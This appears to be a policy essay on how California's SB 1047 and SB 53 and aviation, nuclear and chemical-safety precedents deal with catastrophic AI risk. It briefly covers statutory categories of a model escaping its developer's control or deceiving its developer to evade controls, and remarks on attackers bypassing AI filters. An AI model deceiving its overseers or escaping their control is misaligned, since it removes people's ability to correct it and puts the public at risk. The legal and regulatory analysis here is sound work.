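The bill gave no number for "mass casualties". The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, objected to the $500 million figure because a company could hardly judge from early tests how much damage a model might do. It wanted companies to deal with any model that could help attack critical infrastructure, however much damage was likely. That change would have made this part of the definition a capability threshold.

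An earlier version of SB 1047 counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have used a knife instead. They replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harm from publicly available information. Asking what a model adds, as uplift studies do, makes sense for information but works badly for a machine that acts by itself.

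### From excluding danger to taking care

SB 1047's central duty changed twice in five months. In the March 2024 version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. If it could not, it had to put safeguards and a way to shut the model down in place before training began. Industry groups called this a catch-22, since a company cannot test a model it has not trained. The Senate staff replied that a company only had to determine *whether* it could rule out the danger, and they expected that most could not.

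The Assembly committee removed that step in June. The amended bill instead required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take "reasonable care".

"Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care" differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a company runs every test its competitors run and the results are ambiguous, as Anthropic later found with its tests of biological knowledge. The company has probably taken reasonable care, but it could hardly claim reasonable assurance that the model is safe. Under the June wording, it would have had to do more work or withhold the model. Under the August wording, it would have had a good defence, although the bill still barred the release of a model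 that posed an unreasonable risk.

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence law. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", and courts ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. "Unreasonable risk" also comes from negligence law, and Congress has used it in product safety laws, including the 1966 law that authorizes federal safety standards for cars.

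Accountants use "reasonable assurance" for the high but not absolute confidence that an audit provides. Before the NRC licenses a reactor to operate, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. The June version of SB 1047 used the same phrase, which made it closer to reactor licensing than anything else in either Californian bill. The resemblance does not show that the bill borrowed from nuclear regulation, because the phrase is common in American regulation and Wiener said he had drawn on the example of AI companies.

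Negligence law weighs the probability of harm without setting an acceptable level. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as a formula, under which a person is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a better filter costs an AI company $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the attack would cost $10 billion. The filter then saves an expected $2 million a year, so omitting it would be careless. If the real chances were ten times lower, the filter would save only $200,000 a year, and omitting it would not be careless.

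Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but a court applying SB 1047 would still have needed some view of probabilities that nobody could estimate well. The British ALARP duty is based on the same factors but favours safety more. It would require the pressure-relief system in the earlier example, which cost 2.5 times its expected benefit, while Hand's formula would not.

In April, Senate staff had written that reasonableness was a common standard in tort law, but that it appeared in so many of the bill's definitions that companies might not know what to do. They wanted "concrete benchmarks and standards", which would also help prosecutors. Wiener left the details to later guidance because the field was changing too fast for a statute to specify them.

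### The engine and the electric motor

Other industries came up most directly at an Assembly Judiciary Committee hearing on 2 July 2024 (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024). Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce compared SB 1047 to a law requiring designers of engines above a certain horsepower to certify that nobody could use one to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designers would be liable for the result "even if their component was not defective". The Chamber had already argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm (CalChamber, 2024).

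The best-known version of this objection came from Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and AI investor, in June 2024. He called an electric motor a technology that becomes an application when it is put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too weak to be useful. He wanted lawmakers to regulate the applications instead.

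Wiener answered Bennett by pointing to cars, planes and ships. A person who deliberately crashes a plane into a building is responsible for it, he said, but the law still expects the manufacturer to design the plane in a way that reduces risk. He also denied that the bill required developers to guarantee safety. They would have to test for very large harms and take steps to make them less likely. Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, whereas under existing tort law anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer.

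Bennett is right that, under product law, the maker of a sound component is usually not liable for what somebody else builds with it. But engines are an awkward example for her side, because the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them separately from aircraft. An engine's maker must show that the design meets safety standards before an airline can fly with it. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for putting duties on the maker of a component, but a weaker one for duties to prevent misuse, because nobody expects the engine's maker to prevent a hijacking.

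Ng's argument depends on the motor being a minor part of what a bomb-maker needs. Motors are easy to buy, so refusing to sell one would stop nobody. A model that supplied the expertise an attacker lacked would contribute much more, and SB 1047 was about such models. Whether any existed in 2024 was a separate dispute. The Assembly staff thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, and the bill's limit was above GPT-4.

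The objection is harder to answer when people other than the developer modify a model. Under the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a copy until someone retrained it with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a range of modifications. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), 65 million times the roughly 200,000 that the company's own guidance implied could begin to change a model's behaviour.

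Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of several software companies, argued that it was too early to regulate AI. He said that nobody regulated cars in 1900, and that the risks of AI and the tests for them were still hypothetical. He preferred to fund research and publish good benchmarks, which companies would feel public pressure to pass. Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time the government regulated cars in the 1960s.

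Stoica is right that a safety rule needs a test. But cars killed people a few at a time, so evidence built up as the industry grew. A catastrophe that could kill thousands at once would provide that kind of evidence only after it had happened.

Stoica also observed that safer cars, planes and ships cost more to build, and concluded that the bill's thresholds for cost and computing power pushed developers in the wrong direction. This misreads the bill, which attached duties to models above the thresholds but did not cap spending. The bill could still have given a company a reason to stay just below the thresholds.

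Supporters cited other industries mainly to show that AI lacked ordinary oversight. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that society does not let companies grade their own homework in pharmaceuticals, aerospace or food safety. That month he, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig told the state's leaders that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. At the July hearing, witnesses for the bill cited social media as the mistake to avoid.

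None of these supporters proposed a limit from the industries they named. Nuclear power played an even smaller part. The staff analyses mention nuclear technology only in connection with weapons or war, as in the 2023 statement by AI scientists and executives that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison is about how bad the harm could be, whereas reactor safety goals limit how often an accident may happen.

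### The August amendments and the veto

The change to "reasonable care" was one of several in August. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that supported the bill, reported that many of them came from Anthropic. The amended bill no longer let the Attorney General sue over negligence before a catastrophe, and companies no longer had to submit safety reports under penalty of perjury. Developers of open models gained more protection when other people modified their models. Wiener also dropped the planned state agency for frontier models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters*, a nine-member board appointed by the governor and the legislature would replace it.

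The change to the Attorney General's powers moved the bill furthest from how the older industries are regulated. Nuclear and aviation regulators act before an accident, by refusing a licence or grounding an aircraft. After the August change, SB 1047 relied more on companies' fear of being sued after an accident. That can work for a company that expects to survive the lawsuit, but damages from a catastrophe could exceed what even a large company can pay.

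Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but, without citing any other industry, called for rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

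The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had made the point about size in April, and it is a fair criticism of a size limit used alone. Regulators of chemical plants, though, have long used size as a first filter. British rules on major accidents apply to sites that store at least 10 tonnes of chlorine, with stricter duties from 25 tonnes. An accident at a site with nine tonnes can still kill people, but ordinary safety law covers that site. The quantity only determines which operators must document their precautions in detail. SB 1047 used 10²⁶ operations in much the same way, though nobody seems to have defended it with that comparison.

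Newsom's preference for judging an AI system by the setting where it is used is hard to apply to general chatbots. A hospital's diagnostic tool has an obvious setting, but someone seeking help with a pathogen would probably use the same chatbot as everyone else.

### Tobacco, oil and the internet

On the day of the veto, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and took its main historical lessons from three cases:

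| Case | What happened | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Its early designers put connection ahead of security, which was hard to add later | Early choices about design and rules tend to last |
| Tobacco | Companies knew of the harm from their own research and hid it | The public needs to see what companies know |
| Fossil fuels | Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming well, while the industry disputed it in public | Good forecasts can justify acting early, and outsiders need to be able to check companies' claims |

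In all three cases, the group was interested in who had information and when they acted on it. None of the cases supplied a tolerated level of risk, and tobacco could not have, since no regulator ever set a safe number of deaths from smoking. The choice of cases favoured disclosure, whereas a group that had studied reactors or airliners in the same depth would also have had to discuss licensing and numerical targets.

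The group used a nuclear comparison to answer critics who wanted proof of harm before acting. It argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do enormous damage. The example supports acting on forecasts in general, but physicists can calculate the effects of an explosion far better than anyone can forecast the effects of an AI model.

### Fifty people, a billion dollars and no probability

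Wiener presented SB 53 as the successor to the vetoed bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill was meant to carry out the working group's recommendations and relied on transparency to ensure safety. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

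Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
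- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere, and it does not count falls in share prices as damage. Because the figures apply to a single incident, five separate attacks that killed 40 people each would all fall below the threshold.

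"Foreseeable" and "material" exclude far-fetched or trivial risks, but they don't specify when a risk is too high. On an F–N graph, SB 53 would set the number of people but not the frequency. One company could accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of such an incident, another could insist on 1 in a million, and both could comply.

HSE's criterion for industrial accidents also starts at 50 people, and it does set a limit on frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. The shared number is probably a coincidence. HSE counts only deaths, while an incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would qualify under SB 53. No known statement by the bill's drafters mentions HSE.

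SB 53 requires a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them and applies safeguards. The company must also describe its approach to building national and international standards into the framework. The law does not prescribe any particular standard, so limits from other industries could enter the framework only if the company chose them. The company must then follow the framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. These requirements are stricter than the Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforces, but the company still writes the rules that the state enforces.

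SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most other respects:

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Likelihood | "Unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| Release of a dangerous model | Unlawful if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
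| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2026 | None |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training, or 30% for repeated violations | $1 million |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the bill's main duties. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed both provisions to meet opponents' concerns. One of the bill's sponsors said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Anthropic supported the bill but would have preferred federal rules.

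The reporting rules are the part of SB 53 most like the practice of older industries. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The office will publish incident summaries each year from 2027. Reactor and aviation regulators used similar records to estimate how often parts fail, so the reports could eventually supply some of the missing probabilities for AI.

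Darius Emrani, a supporter of SB 53 quoted in Wiener's press release, offered a precedent closer to AI. A former autonomous vehicle engineer who runs a company that tests AI agents, he argued that transparency had made self-driving cars safer. California does require developers of self-driving cars to report collisions, but collisions are easy to recognise and happen often enough to count, unlike near misses with biological weapons.

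### Auditors, and two other states

SB 53 left open who would check the companies' work. Two later bills address this, and Newsom reportedly signed both in September 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes the first as it stood in July 2025. AI auditors would have to enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards whenever a state law required an audit. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the standards would affect frontier developers only if another law required them to be audited.

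The second, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney, in its 2025 form would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. This certification could make "reasonable care" more definite, because a court could ask whether the company had met the certifier's standard. In practice, the certifiers would also have decided how much risk was acceptable.

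New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version set a higher severity threshold, 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and, like SB 1047, banned releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Illinois, a 2025 bill, HB 3506, also used a threshold of 100 people and would have required yearly outside audits, but it too let companies decide what probability of harm to tolerate.

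## The one-in-a-billion aviation target in AI proposals

California's legislators defined a catastrophe but did not say how often one may happen. Since 2024, writers on frontier AI have cited aviation's probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight-hour as an example of a clear limit. Engineers use this figure to check the design of equipment against one kind of failure at a time, and they do not apply it to software. It is not the rate at which airliners may crash, though it is easily mistaken for that.

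### What the figure covers

American regulations require manufacturers to design an airliner's systems so that any catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on how to comply, defined a catastrophic failure as one that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing", and "extremely improbable" as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight-hour. Manufacturers may comply by another method if they can satisfy the FAA that it works.

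In the current version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the figure is the last step on a scale:

| Failure condition | Effect | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to do their job properly; a few people may be seriously hurt or killed | About 10⁻⁷ |
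| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which faults cause it. Engineers list these conditions, grade each by severity, and estimate how often faults could combine to produce it. Suppose an aircraft loses pitch control only if two hydraulic systems fail on the same one-hour flight, and each system fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the one-in-a-billion limit. But if both systems depend on a shared pipe that bursts once in 10 million hours, the probability is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the limit.

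The shared pipe would also break the FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The rule sets no numerical threshold and makes rare exceptions for failures that are physically implausible.

### From one in a million to one in a billion

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours, and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check that total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

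10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. It has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. It warns that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would be expected to occur 0.3 times, so it would probably never happen to any of the aircraft, which is what the FAA means by "extremely improbable". If all 100 conditions were at the limit, 30 failures would be expected. At the accident rate the British started from, which covers every cause, 300 accidents would be expected. Anyone who reads 10⁻⁹ as the permitted crash rate is therefore using a figure 1,000 times lower than that British rate.

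The figure also doesn't vary with the number of deaths. A failure that kills two people and one that kills 400 are both catastrophic and have the same limit, so the upper end of the FAA's scale has nothing like the slope of an F–N curve.

The comparison with nuclear reactors changes too. The NRC's core-melt figure is about 11 times looser per hour than 10⁻⁹, but it covers every way a plant's core could melt. An airliner's 100 conditions together may reach 10⁻⁷ per hour, about nine times looser than the reactor figure.

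For the FAA, meeting the one-in-a-billion target is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. In 1988 the agency considered it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors. It also does not ask for probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests.

### Why software is different

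The 1988 guidance excluded software from the method because nobody could assess "the number or kinds of software errors, if any" that remained after development. Engineers can record how often a valve or pump wears out and fails. Software failures come from errors present from the start, not from wear, and those errors show up when particular inputs trigger them.

Testing cannot fill this gap, as Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), showed. The two NASA researchers took a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for a single failure would take:

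| Copies under test | Expected time to one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would still be weak evidence, and such systems were so expensive that there were rarely more than ten copies. The times would be a tenth as long under the looser aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Butler and Finelli then considered two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

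The other shortcut is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program and a voting system overrules any version that errs. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, they would produce a joint failure about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard places. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that even after a century of testing without a joint failure, the true rate could be hundreds of times higher than the calculated one.

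The same problem affects layered AI safeguards. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss one in a million. But if the same tricks often fool both filters, so that the second misses one in ten of the requests the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000.

Some later work is more optimistic about modest targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) reports that, under certain assumptions, about 4.6 million successful tests support a claim of one failure in a million with 99% confidence. On the test setup it describes, a 32-core computer could run that many tests on a small program in about eight minutes. A claim of one in a billion would need 4.6 billion tests, which would take just over five days. These failure rates are per test, and a flight control program may process ten inputs a second,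 so one failure in a billion inputs would mean about one every three years for each aircraft in continuous use. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Aviation regulators therefore control how engineers write software instead of measuring how often it fails. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous the development has to be. Developers write requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the program meets them. At the strictest level, tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect its outcome. The FAA accepts this work in place of a failure rate, so developers don't have to claim that a flight control program will fail less than once in a billion hours.

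### The 737 MAX

All of this depends on grading the failure correctly. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from one sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down when the aircraft appears to be pitched too high. The FAA (2022) listed the system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tail among the safety issues the agency had to resolve before the aircraft could return to service.

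Boeing's hazard assessments had assumed that pilots would recognise such a malfunction and counter it quickly. In 2019 the NTSB, the American accident investigator, found that the crews had not responded as assumed. Boeing had based its assumption on FAA guidance, which did not adequately allow for the effect of several alarms at once. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the aviation blog Satcom Guru, argues that the malfunction should have been rated "hazardous", which implies that Boeing had rated it "major" or lower.

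A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight-hours, and a catastrophic one must be 10,000 times rarer. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so grading a failure below catastrophic also removes the rule against letting one faulty sensor bring down an aircraft. An engineer who grades a failure too low could do every later calculation correctly and still certify a dangerous design.

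Regulators might have corrected the grading, but an international panel found that Boeing had not adequately briefed them about the system (Roll Call, *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification*, 2019). Congress responded with a law in 2020, which led the FAA to emphasise in its 2024 guidance that manufacturers must document failure modes and the time pilots need to respond.

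### How AI proposals cite the figure

Koessler and colleagues cited the 10⁻⁹ limit in June 2024, using the FAA's phrase about "failure conditions" but not explaining that the limit applies to each condition separately. An account of the early 2025 Paris workshop repeated their example.

The other prominent citation is in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, February 2025), from Campos's non-profit, SaferAI. The paper cites the same guidance but describes the figure as the "acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents". This misreads the figure, which applies to a single failure condition, only one of many possible causes of an accident. The paper also converts the limit to one catastrophe per 114,155 "plane years", which assumes that an aircraft flies every hour of the year. At 3,000 hours a year, a billion hours would be about 333,000 years of service.

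The error matters little to their argument, because Campos and colleagues cite the FAA to show that a regulator, rather than each company, decides how much risk is acceptable in aviation, and they do not propose 10⁻⁹ for AI. They also borrow from the industry fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and the practice of protecting employees who report mistakes.

### SaferAI's paired thresholds

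Campos and colleagues want every developer to start with a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a company could describe the harm in words and give only its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

Staff cannot directly check a model against a statement like that, so the company translates it into two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a score on a test of the model's abilities. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work, such as the number of times a month that users get past them. The company sets thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguards must reach a certain strength.

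In a fictional example, a company's model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The company must then protect the model's weights at the third of RAND's five security levels to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and safeguards) determine the third. In an invented example, a model that scores 60% would create a 5% yearly chance of such damage without safeguards. To meet a tolerance of 1%, the safeguards have to remove four-fifths of the risk. If the next model would create a 10% chance, they have to remove nine-tenths. If the best available safeguards still remove only four-fifths, the company can't meet its tolerance, and Campos and colleagues would have it pause development. They expect this to be usual for the worst risks, because developers have few safeguards to choose from and can mainly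 control how capable their models become.

A risk model links the numbers, as in the GovAI proposal. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for example, which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a test built from such tasks could indicate real-world risk.

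The tolerance also works as a budget. A company that wants better coding abilities could accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other sources, within the same total. A limit on the total addresses the problem that several risks that are each acceptable may add up to one that is not, which aviation solved by dividing its total among 100 conditions. But the budget covers one developer, while Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so somebody would still have to divide that total among companies.

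They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, companies should publish their own tolerances, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. Their own examples would need substantial justification under that rule. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is about one in a million per hour, and a 10% yearly chance of damage to infrastructure is about one in 90,000 per hour. Neither is directly comparable with a failure in one aircraft, but regulators of chemical plants or reactors would not normally accept a 10% yearly chance of a serious accident at one site. The examples probably serve more to show how a tolerance can be expressed than to propose a carefully chosen level.

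Campos and colleagues admit that the numerical links between capability and harm are still hard to establish, and that existing methods cannot rigorously show that a safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance. A wrong link would have the same effect as a wrong hazard grade. If experts thought a model scoring 60% could help only amateurs, but it actually helped professionals, the company could meet every paired threshold and still exceed its tolerance. The framework offers some protection by asking companies to monitor for incidents after release and bring in outside auditors.

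### One in a billion of what?

The figure itself is hard to transfer because AI has no equivalent of the flight-hour. Suppose that a company's assistant answers a billion queries a day and that each query represents two minutes of use. The same 10⁻⁹ then allows very different numbers of catastrophes:

| Unit | Catastrophes allowed |
|---|---|
| Each query | 1 a day, or 365 a year |
| Each hour of use by one person | 12 a year |
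| Each hour that the company runs the assistant | 1 in 114,000 years |
| Each model, per year | 1 in a billion years |

The strictest reading of the target is 365 billion times stricter than the loosest. No disaster record could confirm that a system met the strictest reading, and nobody would accept the loosest. Keeping the assistant to one catastrophe in 10,000 years would require a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ per query.

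Unlike the flight software that Butler and Finelli studied, a popular AI system could accumulate a billion hours of use in a month, so its developer could in principle measure quite rare failures. But most of that use comes after release, when the public is already exposed. The developer would also have to recognise each failure among billions of ordinary conversations, and would probably replace the model before collecting enough data. Many catastrophes wouldn't show up as a single bad answer, because an attacker might spread the work over months of harmless-looking questions.

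A failure rate per query is also a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because it assumes that queries arrive more or less at random. If one prompt in a billion would bypass an assistant's safeguards, somebody sending random prompts at 100 a second would need about four months to find it. Real attackers search where they expect weaknesses, and once they find one they can reuse or publish it. The FAA's method deals with "statistically controllable" hazards such as worn parts, rather than deliberate searches for flaws.

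The British regulators could start from one accident in a million flight hours because airliners had flown long enough to establish an accident rate. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, as participants in the Paris workshop also objected. A drafter could follow the same steps with assumed figures. If society accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from frontier AI, and 50 models were in use and each had ten routes to catastrophe, every route would be allowed a 2 × 10⁻⁷ chance a year. But the 1 in 10,000 figure would be a political choice, not one based on an accident record.

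### A standard of proof

The figure can still illustrate how much a manufacturer has to prove. An applicant has to give the FAA "convincing evidence" that a catastrophic failure will not occur in the life of the aircraft type, and should justify the assumptions, data and methods behind any calculation. Few AI developers have had to make a case like that to a regulator. This comparison does not depend on whether 10⁻⁹ is the right number for AI. Koessler and colleagues and the SaferAI framework use the figure in a similar way.

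The defence has a limit, because aviation does not meet that standard of proof with numbers alone. For software, it relies on requirements that engineers can write down and check against the program, not on failure rates. Developers of a large language model cannot do the same, since they train its behaviour rather than specify it line by line. Campos and colleagues concede that, as of early 2025, nobody had a process that could give strong assurance about a language model known to have dangerous capabilities.

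The rule against single failures is easier to apply to AI because it needs no accident record, unit or estimate of probability. An AI company could ask whether one stolen password would expose a model's weights, or whether one bypassed filter would let a user get help with a biological weapon. If either would, the company would have to add a second, separate safeguard, however unlikely it thought the failure was.

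## Nuclear odds in calls for a limit on extinction risk

Aviation's one-in-a-billion target applies to one type of failure in one aircraft, but some AI researchers want a limit on the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three colleagues named a measure of AI risk after Arthur Compton, a physicist who reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb if the odds of destroying the world had been too high. The same year, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, based his comparison on the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown.

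### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few theoretical physicists at Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller asked what such a bomb would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If a bomb started this reaction, and the reaction produced heat faster than the air lost it, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere.

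Oppenheimer took the question to Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for making plutonium and was staying at a lake in Michigan. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Nautilus*, dates the visit to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) places it in the summer of 1942, which fits Bethe's memory. In a 1991 interview with the journalist John Horgan, reported in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had worked on the problem himself and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he got back.

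Bethe was relying on theory, since nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. As Wiescher and Langanke point out, physicists therefore could not strictly rule out ignition before the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test of July 1945. Enrico Fermi offered bets at the test site on whether this would happen, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a classified report in August 1946, a year after the test. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusion would add with the energy that hot air would lose, mainly as X-rays. They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor"; as long as it stays above one, the reaction dies out. Since they had no measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as treating nitrogen nuclei as about as likely to react as their size would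 allow. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the temperature rose. They concluded that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

Later work strengthened the case against ignition. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reaction and found it less likely than the report had assumed. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory called ignition "completely impossible" in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The letter described a simulation of an explosion nearly 20,000 times as powerful as Trinity, which assumed that nitrogen was five times as reactive as the size of its nucleus would allow. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

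### Compton's three in a million

Compton's number became public only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about him in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Ball in Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million, and that the scientists' estimate was below it.

Later writers have given different figures. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test at odds slightly below one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, gives 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times larger than Buck's figure. "Three in a million" and "one in three million" are easy to confuse, and a slip in the exponent would explain the other figure, but a limit that anyone meant to apply could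 not vary by a factor of 90.

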